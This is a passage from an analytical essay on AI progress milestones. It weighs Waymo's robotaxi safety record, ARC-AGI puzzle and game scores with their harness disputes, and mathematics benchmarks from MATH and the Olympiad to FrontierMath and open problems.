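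School buses have been a longer-lasting problem. American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights because children may be crossing the road. Austin's school district recorded 19 violations by Waymo's cars, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a pupil was crossing. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars in December 2025. NHTSA opened a new inquiry in November 2026 because most of the incidents it knows of happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

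Federal investigators are also examining a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo struck a child near a primary school in Santa Monica. One crash isn't enough to tell whether the cars are more or less dangerous to children than human drivers are. The repeated failures around school buses are stronger evidence of a weakness, because a human driver who has learned the rule rarely has to relearn it.

### Does driving need common sense?

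The argument that driving is nearly AI-complete starts from rare situations. A driver may meet a police officer waving traffic through a red light, a street under water or a mattress sliding off a van. There are so many kinds of rare situation that anyone who drives for long will meet some. Engineers can't write a rule for each one, and recordings of past drives won't cover every new one. People manage because they know what officers, floods and mattresses are. A car that managed equally well would need much of people's knowledge of the world, and would then be most of the way to AGI.

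Waymo's troubles fit the first half of this argument well. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that its cars keep encountering unexpected situations they have no script for. One of the November recalls followed a collision in which a Waymo was following an officer's directions when something briefly blocked its view of the officer. A person would normally remember that the officer was still there.

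The conclusion is less convincing, because a car can often get through a situation safely without understanding it. It can avoid a large object in its lane without recognizing it as a mattress, and it can slow down or stop when it is unsure. A car that did this reliably might have an excellent safety record with very little knowledge of the world, even if it delayed the drivers behind it.

Stopping is safe on a quiet street, but it is a bad choice when the car is in front of a fire engine. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found robotaxis disrupting emergency services. In San Francisco, some of Waymo's cars shut down in the road during a power cut.

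A low crash rate is better evidence of constant attention than of common sense. Waymo argues that its rate could not be so low if its cars were unable to handle the challenging situations that people face over a lifetime. Its examples are a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car and another driver running a red light. These situations are dangerous but easy to understand. They require attention and fast braking, so a machine that looks in every direction and is never impaired or distracted has an obvious advantage. Waymo itself names speeding, impairment and distraction among the main causes of fatal crashes.

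People also still supply some of the common sense. When a Waymo encounters an ambiguous situation, it can request advice from a remote assistant. Business Day's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that about 70 of these assistants are on duty at any time, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. According to Waymo, the assistants never steer the car, and its software can reject their advice. In rare cases, American staff may tell a stopped car to creep forward at 3 kilometres per hour, though Waymo had done this only in training.

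Waymo had about 3,000 cars at the time, or roughly 43 for every assistant, so the assistants can't have been driving them. But the ratio doesn't show how much the cars depend on advice, and Futurism's *Here's How Many Remote Operators Waymo Has Per Self-Driving Taxi* points out that Waymo hasn't disclosed how often the assistants step in. A car that needed help only once a day might need it in the very situations the argument is about.

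SAE's definitions allow a Level 4 system to receive advice, so Waymo's use of remote assistants doesn't disqualify it from the easier milestone. But the crash figures reflect the performance of the cars together with those assistants. They also reflect corrections that engineers make to the software after each new kind of failure, so in Chollet's terms the engineers do some of the generalising.

The claim that driving is AI-complete is wrong if "driving" means carrying people safely around mapped cities, because Waymo does that with a system that can't do most other kinds of work. No Level 5 system that works without remote help exists yet, so the question remains open for that kind of driving. Even there, the claim seems exaggerated, since a car needs to understand a police officer's wave but doesn't need unrelated skills such as translating poetry or learning tax law.

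### Karpathy's nines and the order of progress

Andrej Karpathy led Tesla's work on AI for self-driving until 2022. In a 2024 essay, *Self-driving as a case study for AGI*, he treated driving as an early example of what AGI is supposed to do to all kinds of work. He had taken a nearly faultless ride in a Waymo test car about ten years before he could pay for a ride. Even then, the service spread city by city, and it created new jobs in remote support and maintenance as it replaced drivers. If AGI arrives in the same way, an impressive demonstration may come a decade before AGI has much effect.

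In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Karpathy explained why the last part of developing self-driving cars took so long. A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, one that works 99% of the time has two, and one that works 99.9% of the time has three. Each additional nine cuts failures to a tenth, and Karpathy thinks each takes about the same amount of work. He estimated that Tesla gained two or three nines during his five years there.

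A prototype that makes a dangerous mistake every 25 miles would probably look perfect on a short demonstration ride. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have an injury crash about every 265,000 miles. To make its mistakes that rare, the prototype would need roughly four more nines of reliability, each a tenfold reduction in mistakes. At the pace Karpathy remembered from Tesla, this would take seven to ten years, although someone who judged the prototype by the ride might expect a product the following year.

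Karpathy's claim that each additional nine of reliability takes the same amount of work is an impression from experience, and Waymo's published totals can't confirm it because they combine all versions of its software. The work per nine could fall if a better method removed many kinds of failure at once, or rise because the remaining failures are the ones that earlier work didn't fix. His general point doesn't depend on the exact amount of work, and it applies to any milestone that a system can reach by doing something once.

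In forum debates about forecasts, people have cited the slow progress of autonomous driving as evidence that AGI is far off. They argue that driving seems to be a narrow task that needs much less reasoning than AGI, so it should be solved earlier. If AGI were coming by 2035, they would have expected Level 5 cars by 2023, and there were none. One reply was that twelve years is a very long time in AI. In 2011, twelve years before that debate, neural networks were a neglected field, and recognising the contents of a photograph was still a hard problem.

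AI doesn't always master narrower abilities before broader ones. AI systems reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad when no car could yet drive itself everywhere. A language model that gets one answer in ten wrong can still be useful, because someone can read the answer before acting on it, but nobody can sell a car that errs at every tenth junction. The absence of Level 5 cars is therefore weak evidence about when AGI will arrive. It is stronger evidence that Level 5 may be a poor milestone, since it might arrive after systems that many people would already call AGI.

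### How well driving fits the question

Safe driving in mapped cities is an unusually good test of reliability. Failure has more serious consequences than on most benchmarks, and none of the benchmarks in the earlier sections has been tested on a scale close to 271 million miles of driving. The human baseline is imperfect, but it comes from billions of miles of ordinary driving rather than from a few paid volunteers. Judges could agree on the result if they fixed the cities, the type of crash and the required confidence in advance. Under any reasonable choice of those terms, Waymo had reached the milestone on surface streets by 2025.

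Safe autonomous driving is a weak test of general ability. Waymo built its system for driving, mapped the streets and corrected the software for years, so its success shows how far special preparation can go. The system doesn't need GPT-3's range and wouldn't gain any of it by driving better. If "a leap beyond GPT-3" means an advance of the whole field since 2020, the robotaxis are a modest example, because driverless rides already existed that year. They don't count at all if the leap has to keep GPT-3's breadth. A direct comparison with GPT-3 wouldn't tell us much either, since it had no camera and responded far too slowly to brake in an emergency.

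A better test would be whether a general model can learn to drive with about as much practice as a person gets. California requires learners under 18 to complete 50 hours of supervised practice, which is 1,250 miles at 25 miles per hour. Waymo's cars have driven more than 200,000 times as far without a driver. Most of those miles were paid work rather than practice, but the figure also excludes earlier miles with a safety driver and miles in simulation. A system that learned to drive within 50 hours, and could still write letters and answer exam questions afterwards, would show breadth and an ability to learn that GPT-3 lacked. It could still forget people's names overnight or manage projects badly, so it would not necessarily be AGI.

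The comparison would be somewhat unfair to the machine, because a sixteen-year-old has spent years watching traffic and moving around obstacles before the first lesson. That experience counts as prior knowledge in Chollet's formula. A general model, however, may have learned from thousands of hours of dashboard video on the internet, and its developers could quietly add more once they heard about the test. To prevent this, the judges could choose the vehicle at the last moment. They could use a forklift or a small excavator and hold the test in a closed yard.

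Deciding when the model has passed is also difficult. An ordinary driving test takes less than an hour, which is enough for people because the examiner can assume they know what a flood is. The examiner can't assume this of a machine, so the test has the same fault as the bar exam. The judges would have to add many unfamiliar situations, and even then 50 hours of learning followed by a few days of tests couldn't prove that the system was safe for public roads. The test would give better evidence of learning but lose the evidence of reliability that is the driving milestone's strongest feature.

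Mao, Qian and colleagues (2023) took a step in this direction with *GPT-Driver*. They gave GPT-3.5, a successor of GPT-3, a written description of the car's speed and the objects around it, and had it write the car's next positions as a list of coordinates. They trained it further on recordings from nuScenes, a public collection of short drives whose training part lasts about four hours, much less than a learner's practice. But separate software had to find the objects, and the researchers scored the model by comparing its plans with what human drivers had done, so it never had to deal with the consequences of its own steering.

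Waymo's 2024 research model EMMA goes further. It builds on Google's Gemini and turns camera images directly into text describing the planned route, the objects it detects and the road layout. Its developers reported good results on recorded drives. They also reported that it could process only a few images at a time, didn't use the cars' laser sensors and needed a lot of computation. EMMA shows that a general model can be a useful starting point for driving. But because the developers trained it further on driving data, it doesn't show that one model can learn to drive and keep its other abilities.

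Other researchers use world models, which learn to predict how a scene will change when someone acts in it. GAIA-1, which the British company Wayve presented in 2023, generates video of a drive from earlier video, a text description and the car's movements. In 2026, Waymo described a simulator, built on Google DeepMind's world model Genie 3, that can produce camera and laser data for events its cars have hardly ever encountered, such as a tornado. Simulators like this could help with rare situations if they predict them correctly, but that is hard to check for events nobody has recorded. Simulated practice would also have to count towards the 50 hours, because otherwise a developer could get around the limit by running many years of simulated driving in a short time.

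## Learning unfamiliar puzzles and games

Developers can prepare a system for any task they know about in advance, such as driving, so a test of learning needs tasks that nobody could have practised. Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, for this purpose in 2019. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he started with Mike Knoop, has since released two harder versions. GPT-3 scored zero on the first version. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the third version under one set of conditions and 62.7% under another.

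### Puzzles with a hidden rule

Each ARC-AGI-1 task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Real grids can be as large as 30 by 30 cells and use ten colours. The invented task below has only three rows, with letters for colours and dots for empty cells.

```
             Input     Output

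Example 1    . B .     . . .
             . . .     . . .
             . . .     . B .

Example 2    R . .     . . .
             . . G     R . .
             R . .     R . G

Test         . Y B       ?
             . . .
             . G .
```

In the first example, the blue cell moves from the top row to the bottom. Turning the grid upside down would do that, and so would moving every coloured cell down two rows. The second example rules out both, because turning its grid upside down would change nothing and a move of two rows would push the green cell off the edge. Both examples fit a rule in which coloured cells fall until they reach the bottom or land on another cell. Under this rule, the yellow cell in the test grid lands on the green one, and the blue cell falls to the bottom right corner.

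The puzzle takes no schooling, only the basic understanding of objects and space that nearly everyone has. Solving it helps little with the next task, which has a different rule. People take about 30 seconds on average to solve an ARC-AGI-1 task, according to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The foundation's contest report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), says every version of the test was designed to be "easy for humans, hard for AI".

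ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but required longer reasoning. A solver may have to apply several rules in sequence or work out what a symbol means within the task. People need about five minutes per task. The foundation tested the tasks on more than 400 untrained people to make sure each task was solvable.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaced the puzzles with turn-based games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells, so reflexes don't matter. The player has at most five keys, an undo button and the ability to click on a cell. With no explanation of the controls or how to win, the player has to experiment, infer the rules, guess the goal and plan a way to reach it. The first level is easy enough to serve as a lesson, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

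The benchmark has 135 games. The foundation published 25 as a demonstration, and *Schema* (2026), a paper about an agent that plays them, counts 183 levels in that set. Another 55 games are "semi-private", for testing commercial models over the internet, and the last 55 are for the foundation's competition.

A system's score depends on how many moves it needs compared with people who are also seeing the game for the first time. The score for a completed level is:

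level score = (human moves ÷ AI moves)²

A system that takes 100 moves where people take 10 gets 1%. Beating the human number earns a small bonus, but it can't raise a game's score above 100%. The first level counts once, the second twice and so on. If a system matches people on the first four levels of a six-level game, takes twice as many moves as they do on the fifth and fails the sixth, its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 × 0.25) ÷ 21, or about 54%.

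The human number is the median among those who completed the level. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games is true of people collectively. If only two of the ten testers finished a game, a typical person would probably fail it. A score of 100% therefore represents a successful human player, which is a higher standard than an average one.

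### Scores since 2020

Over four years, larger language models raised the best score on ARC-AGI-1 only from 0% to 5%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). Scores then jumped with o3, a reasoning model, which writes a long chain of thought before it answers. For ARC-AGI-2, eWeek reported scores between 0% and 1.3% at launch, and ARC Prize published results and prices in late 2025. The latest figures in the table, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

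| Test | Date | System | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% | – |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2023 | GPT-4 | near 0% | – |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% | – |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | o3 preview | 75.7% | $26 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | o3 preview, with 172 times the computation | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | – |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.3% | $0.004 |
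| ARC-AGI-2 | Late 2025 | Winner of the ARC Prize contest | 24% | $0.20 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Late 2025 | Software built on Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | $30 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | – |

On ARC-AGI-3, the best models' scores fell back to near zero. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported a top score of 0.37% at launch, when the human baseline was the second-best of ten players. After the foundation changed the baseline to the median of the players who finished, the top launch score became 0.50%, for Claude Opus 4.6. If every game had six levels, a system could get that score by completing only the first level, at human pace, in about six of the 55 semi-private games and no levels in the rest.

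The next models did little better. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and Opus 4.8 scored 1.5%, according to the blogger Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. Then GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, and Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. Astra's two scores followed in September.

### Why Astra has two scores

Between moves in a game, a language model keeps only what the harness sends back to it. ARC Prize's Standard harness sends back any notes the model wrote, but not its private reasoning. The Provider Adapter harness uses features the model's maker offers to its customers. For Astra, it preserves the private reasoning and shortens old parts of the conversation when they get too long, a step OpenAI calls compaction.

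The dispute over these settings began with GPT-5.6 Sol. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it was puzzled by the model's low score because the model had beaten the video game Pokémon FireRed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 38.3% once OpenAI turned on retained reasoning and compaction. That is almost five times the official 7.8%, but OpenAI claimed only a tripling, so the two scores probably come from different sets of games.

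Chollet replied that a harness built for the benchmark was not allowed, but general settings available to every customer were. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result. The table shows the scores and total costs from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. "Effort" is a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
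| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

Memory affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. Oddly, within the Standard harness, it scored much higher with no reasoning effort than with low effort, possibly because a model without private reasoning does its thinking in the visible notes, which the harness keeps.

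The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that headlines comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% used scores from two different tests, and admitted that its own coverage had done the same. In the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, still a very large gain for models released within a few months of each other.

The Standard harness is better for comparing models because they all play under the same conditions. The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing a model with people, because ARC Prize's human testers could remember their thinking from one move to the next without writing everything down. ARC Prize still expects a future AGI to solve the games in the Standard harness, which is reasonable, though that harness partly tests how well a model takes notes.

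With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, described this in OpenAI's launch announcement as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". The low move counts surprised the foundation, which had expected AI to need many more moves than people even when it solved a game.

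### Do the scores show learning?

Critics have long pointed out that a program can solve many ARC-AGI-1 tasks by brute force. The winning program in a 2020 contest tried combinations of hand-written operations until one of them reproduced the examples. It solved about 20% of the secret tasks, while GPT-3 solved none that year. ARC Prize has since said that simple enumeration could reach up to 50%, so a score that high was possible without any general ability.

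OpenAI had not revealed how o3 worked, but ARC Prize suspected that it also searched, this time through possible solutions described in words, with a trained model steering it towards promising ones. If so, the searching does not by itself count against o3, since a person solving the grid puzzle above also considers and rejects a few rules. A solver should be judged by how few bad ideas it has to try.

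The games make blind search much less effective. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes a preview contest that allowed up to 96,000 moves in a single game and used the number of moves only to break ties. In the final version, the foundation stops a system once it has used five times the human number of moves on a level. A system can still search through simulated moves without counting toward this limit, but it first has to learn enough of the rules to simulate them correctly.

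Another objection is that the high scores depend on enormous amounts of computation. ARC Prize paid people about $5 per ARC-AGI-1 task, so o3's best result cost roughly 900 times as much as human work. Astra's 99.9% cost about $342 per game, or about 19 times the $18 or so that human testers received for each game they completed, including a bonus. That ratio is much lower than o3's, though it comes from a different test. The price affects whether anyone would use such a system, but it is weak evidence of how well the system learns. Chollet's formula for intelligence includes prior knowledge and experience but not computation.

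Special training is a more serious problem. OpenAI had trained the o3 preview on 75% of the public ARC-AGI-1 training tasks, and ARC Prize had no version without that training to compare it with. A developer can also have a model invent similar tasks, solve them, check the answers and learn from the successful solutions. After millions of repetitions, the model could have practised on such a wide range of tasks that a secret task would hardly be new to it. ARC Prize believes something like this happened with the first two versions of ARC-AGI, by accident or on purpose.

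Its evidence includes a remark in the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. Language models receive ARC grids as numbers, and the foundation's prompt included neither the benchmark's name nor the colour each number stood for. The model still wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the correct colours. This shows that the model had learned the format well, but not how much that raised its score.

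Opus 5 drew similar suspicions because Anthropic developed it after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public. Its improvement over Opus 4.8 was far smaller on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private set of puzzle games, than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game with common mechanics, Opus 5 wrote out the hidden rules before its first move. It did worse than Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, but his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

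Human players have also had practice, since many of the testers must have played video games. If training on thousands of games makes a model good at learning new ones, it has gained a real ability, but it is unclear how far that ability extends. Training on puzzle games could prepare a model for every secret game in ARC-AGI-3 without making it any better at learning the procedures of an unfamiliar office.

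The last objection is that the models may have failed at first because they had trouble seeing the grid, in which case their low scores were weak evidence about their ability to learn. Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues (2026) rewrote five of the public ARC-AGI-3 games as short lines of text in *DiG-bench*. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.40% on the semi-private games, completed every level of all five in about as many moves as people took.

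The foundation had argued earlier that poor vision was not what held the models back. With software written by researchers at Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one version of a game while receiving the same kind of input. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the software. But software written for particular games might make up for poor vision as well as poor reasoning, so this result doesn't settle the matter. The rewriting experiment doesn't settle it either, because the public games are easier than the secret ones, and whoever turns a picture into a line of text has already decided which objects matter. Poor vision probably explains some of the early failures but is unlikely to explain all of them.

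### Why passing is not enough

ARC Prize has consistently said that solving its tests would not prove that a system is AGI. It said this about o3, which still failed some very easy tasks, and again about Astra. But it defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and the games are meant to measure efficient learning. If Astra learns new games in half as many moves as people do, one may wonder what it still lacks to qualify as AGI.

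Being good at learning these games doesn't establish that a system can learn everything else, partly because the games cover a small range of skills. ARC Prize points out that they have fixed rules and definite goals, and that the same move in the same situation always has the same result. Learning to manage a team, by contrast, involves goals that nobody has stated clearly and people who change their minds. Still, a system that is bad at learning simple games can't be AGI, since people can learn them.

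The games are also short. The designers intended each to take a person no more than about 20 minutes, so a system can finish one without remembering anything the next day. Someone learning a trade has to build on last month's lessons. GPT-5 scored zero on long-term memory storage, which is this kind of ability, and a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 wouldn't show that a system has it.

ARC Prize had announced before Astra succeeded that success would not count as proof of AGI, so it would be unfair to accuse it of changing the standard afterward. Its standard for when AGI has arrived is more questionable. In 2024, it wrote that we will know AGI is here when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. People can try to create such a task and fail, but that would not establish that it is impossible. The standard would be more useful with a limit, such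 as a year of attempts by independent designers with a fixed budget.

The successive versions show that such tasks are getting harder to find. It took five years for a language model to score above 75% on ARC-AGI-1, about 16 months for one to reach 90% on ARC-AGI-2, and six months for one to reach 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 in the more generous harness. Progress probably sped up partly because developers paid more attention to the tests, but even a well-prepared model would not have scored well if it could not learn the secret games.

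### The newly invented board game

In 2022, a participant in a forum discussion predicted that GPT-4 would play a newly invented board game worse than a human beginner. Such a test is attractive as a milestone because anyone can understand it, and a new game has no opening books or recorded matches to memorise. Unlike in ARC-AGI-3, the players know the rules from the start. Pokémon FireRed would have been unsuitable because many guides to it are online.

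GPT-4's near-zero score on ARC-AGI-1 is indirect evidence that the prediction was right. Later models have been tested on DiG-bench, a more relevant benchmark for which Battleday and colleagues invented 70 text games with hidden rules. In one game, lilies grow only on the graves of roses. In another, knaves start telling the truth when knights outnumber them.

Many of the games have a "creative mode", in which players can experiment without using up the moves allowed for a level. In one game, a player has learned to build a bridge over a barrier, but on the third level the barrier is three times as wide. In creative mode, the player finds that standing on a certain symbol makes the bridge three times as long. The player then has to carry the symbol to the barrier in the real game and build the bridge there.

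Between May and August 2026, the best model, Opus 5, beat 50 of the 70 games, and Gemini 3.1 Pro beat 18. When the researchers told Gemini the rules and winning conditions, but gave it no advice on strategy, it beat 69, so its difficulty was almost entirely in discovering the rules. On this evidence, a language model that was no longer the newest could play an unfamiliar game well once it knew the rules, the ability the forum participant doubted.

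These games have no opponent, though, and playing a board game means anticipating someone who is trying to win. The study also didn't measure how well human beginners do when they know the rules. A direct test could give the same rule sheet to a model and a group of beginners, then have the model play against the beginners. It would take many matches, because even 60 wins out of 100 would barely be enough to show that the model was the better player.

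The hidden-rule version was still hard for models in August 2026. Together, the models playing without extra tools solved only nine of the 20 most difficult games. At least one person solved each of the 70 games on the first attempt, but Battleday and colleagues recruited many of their players from academia and puzzle communities and counted the best result among them. So Opus 5's score of 50 might be higher than a typical person's.

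DiG-bench also provides a check on ARC-AGI-3. A version of Opus 5 with extra software, called Prime Agent, had scored 95.5% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. On the 20 hardest DiG-bench games, it did no better than Opus 5 without the software. This would be expected if the software helped with the format of the ARC-AGI-3 games more than with learning in general. Astra came out after these experiments, so they don't show whether its ability carries over any better.

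### Puzzles and games as the milestone

GPT-3's zero on ARC-AGI-1 is more informative than a zero on ARC-AGI-3 would be. One screen of an ARC-AGI-3 game has 4,096 cells, twice the number of tokens in GPT-3's context window, so GPT-3 could not have processed even the first screen. Many of the larger ARC-AGI-1 tasks would not have fit either, but the smaller ones would have. GPT-4o had a much longer context window and still scored only 5% on ARC-AGI-1, so a short window can't have been the main problem.

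These tests avoid driving's weaknesses as a benchmark. General-purpose language models achieved the high scores, so the advance didn't sacrifice GPT-3's breadth. Keeping tasks secret makes it hard to succeed by memorising answers, and the games were new to both the people and the models. The main weakness is that developers can train models on similar tasks once they know the format. A new format would test learning better, but its first results would be the most informative, and a forecaster can't name a test that nobody has designed yet.

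The evidence on reliability is mixed. Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at all six effort settings in the Provider Adapter, so its success there was not one lucky run, but its scores in the Standard harness ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. If a forecaster had chosen 90% on ARC-AGI-3 as the milestone without specifying the harness, one official result would now meet it and another would fall well short.

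A 2020 bet that a model would score 75% on ARC-AGI-1 would have had a clearer outcome. The o3 preview passed 75% in December 2024, after more than four years in which language models had barely improved on GPT-3's score of zero. It still failed puzzles that ordinary people found easy. The winner might have had to argue about OpenAI's use of the public training tasks, but no one could reasonably have claimed that the bet required AGI.

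## Solving hard mathematics

Mathematics has problems with known answers, as ARC-AGI does, but it also has unsolved problems, and a judge can check a proposed solution even to those. GPT-3 solved about 5% of the contest problems in MATH. When that dataset was released in 2021, at least one person called it pointless because the problems were so far beyond machine learning. Many people also thought that mathematics required real reasoning, since one wrong step can ruin a proof.

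### The forecasts for MATH

The Hypermind contest that produced the MMLU forecast in 2021 also covered MATH. Jacob Steinhardt, the computer scientist who commissioned the contest, reviewed the results in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022). When the forecasts were made, the best system solved 6.9% of the problems, and the forecasters expected 12.7% by 30 June 2022. Google announced that day that its language model Minerva had solved 50.3%.

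Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, to predict the best score in 2026. The group saw only about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50.3%, even four years later. The Hypermind forecasters had expected just over 50% by mid-2025. By the start of that year, the best score was 94.8%, according to the forecasting site Metaculus, which resolved Barnett's *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021).

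Minerva had 540 billion parameters, about three times as many as GPT-3 but far fewer than the 10^35 that Hendrycks and colleagues had extrapolated for a score of 40%. Google had trained it further on scientific papers and mathematical web pages. It wrote out its solutions step by step, and Google used the most common answer among many attempts as the final one. The forecasters had little evidence beyond the scores of GPT-2 and GPT-3, which used none of these methods. Much of Minerva's advantage other than size was preparation for mathematics.

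### The Olympiad bet

At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), school pupils write proofs for six problems over two days. In early 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two writers on AI risk who disagreed about how abruptly AI would advance, published their odds that an AI would win a gold medal by 2025. Yudkowsky put the chance above 16%, while Christiano put it below 8%, and below 4% for solving the hardest problem.

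In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano also worked out how much the result should affect their reputations as forecasters. Each would gain according to how much more probability he had given to what happened. Measured in bits, where one bit doubles a forecaster's weight relative to the other, the gains are:

- if an AI wins gold, Yudkowsky gains log₂(0.16 ÷ 0.08) = 1 bit
- if no AI does, Christiano gains log₂(0.92 ÷ 0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits

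Christiano had raised his estimate for gold after looking at past problems, because some that are hard for people are easy for a specialised program. A former medallist in the same discussion cited the 2015 Olympiad as an example. Two of its problems were geometry that a computer can turn into algebra, and two others were equations of familiar types. A specialised program might have scored 35 of the 42 points that year without coming close to solving the sixth problem.

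At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, both built for mathematics, solved four of the six problems and came within a point of gold. But they took up to three days on some problems, and people had first translated the problems into a formal language. A year later, an experimental OpenAI language model reached gold level under contest conditions. Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* quotes OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, who said the model worked in two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or internet access and wrote its proofs in ordinary language.

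Google DeepMind also reached gold level in 2025. According to the betting page *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano had said he would concede if there was a credible announcement that an AI built before 15 July 2025 had fully solved enough problems for gold. Yudkowsky won the bet under that rule.

The medal is weaker evidence of progress than the bet suggests. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* points out that the problems the models solved were easy to medium by Olympiad standards. The sixth problem, which they didn't solve, was so hard that only two others since 2000 have had the same difficulty rating. Epoch AI concluded that the models had become more reliable at a level AI had already reached. OpenAI's model gave no answer to the sixth problem. Its developers told Scientific American that this was progress, because earlier models tended to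 make something up.

### FrontierMath Tier 4

Epoch AI built FrontierMath to stay difficult for longer. Its problems range from upper undergraduate to research level, with the hardest in Tier 4. Each has a definite answer that a program can check.

| Date | Model | Tier 4 score | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Best model at launch | about 5% | Original |
| Late 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | Original |
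| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | Original |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | about 88% | Corrected |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | Corrected |

The correction partly explains the jump between spring and June. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing firm that reported the Fable 5 score, counts 135 corrected problems and twelve deleted ones across FrontierMath, about two-fifths of the total. If Tier 4 had the same share of faults, and every fault made a right answer count as wrong, a perfect model would have scored about 58% on the original version. GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% would then correspond to about 65% on the problems without faults. Even with this generous adjustment, the best score in July 2025 would have been below 10%, so most of the rise over 14 months was real.

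OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has the questions and solutions for 28 of the original 48 problems. But Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 and 55% of the 20 that Epoch AI withheld. The difference is not statistically significant, and leaked solutions would produce a difference in the opposite direction.

Tier 4 also lacks a good human baseline. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a test in which about forty strong students and specialists, working in teams, had four and a half hours to attempt 23 of the benchmark's questions. OpenAI's o4-mini beat the average team but not the teams' combined result. Mathematicians usually spend longer than an afternoon on research problems, so the test provides little evidence of what they can do with more time.

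### Problems nobody had solved

Training data cannot contain the solution to an open problem if the problem really is open. In October 2025, OpenAI researchers announced that GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing these problems, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found the solutions in existing papers, as The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* recounts.

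In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs in a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* followed in August. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting of the ten results used recent ideas from other mathematicians without proper credit. *Hurtling through 2026* had predicted in January that no AI would get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the summer this prediction seemed too cautious, though on closer inspection that was less clear.

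On 8 September, OpenAI published a proof that smooth fluid motion can break down under the Navier–Stokes equations. Whether it can is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each one. About 10,000 copies of a model worked on it for 88 hours, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. Another model then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

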